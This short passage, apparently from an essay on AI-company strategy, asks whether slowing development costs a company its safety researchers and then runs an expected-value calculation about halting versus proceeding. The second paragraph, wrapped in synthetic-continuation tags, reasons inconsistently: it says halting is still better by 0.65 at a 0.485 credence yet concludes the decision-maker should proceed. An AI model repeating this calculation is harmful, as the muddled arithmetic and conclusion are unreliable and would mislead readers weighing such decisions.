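A company that slows down could plausibly lose its best safety researchers to rivals, because many researchers want to study the most capable systems. But researchers also leave companies that press on, so the risk depends on whether more of them would leave after a slowdown. Amodei's account of recruitment supports the opposite scenario, in which careful companies attract staff, but his evidence comes only from people who accepted an offer. It would be better to compare how many researchers joined and left OpenAI before and after its pause in September.

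If that comparison favoured the warning, the size of the difference would still matter. Suppose a slowdown had a 10% chance of driving researchers away, making halting worse by 20, and a 4% chance of attracting them, making halting better by 20. Halting's expected value would fall by 1.2. At a credence of 0.5 in future A, halting would still be better than proceeding, but by 3.8 instead of 5. At a credence of 0.485, halting was better by only 0.65, so the decision-maker should now proceed.
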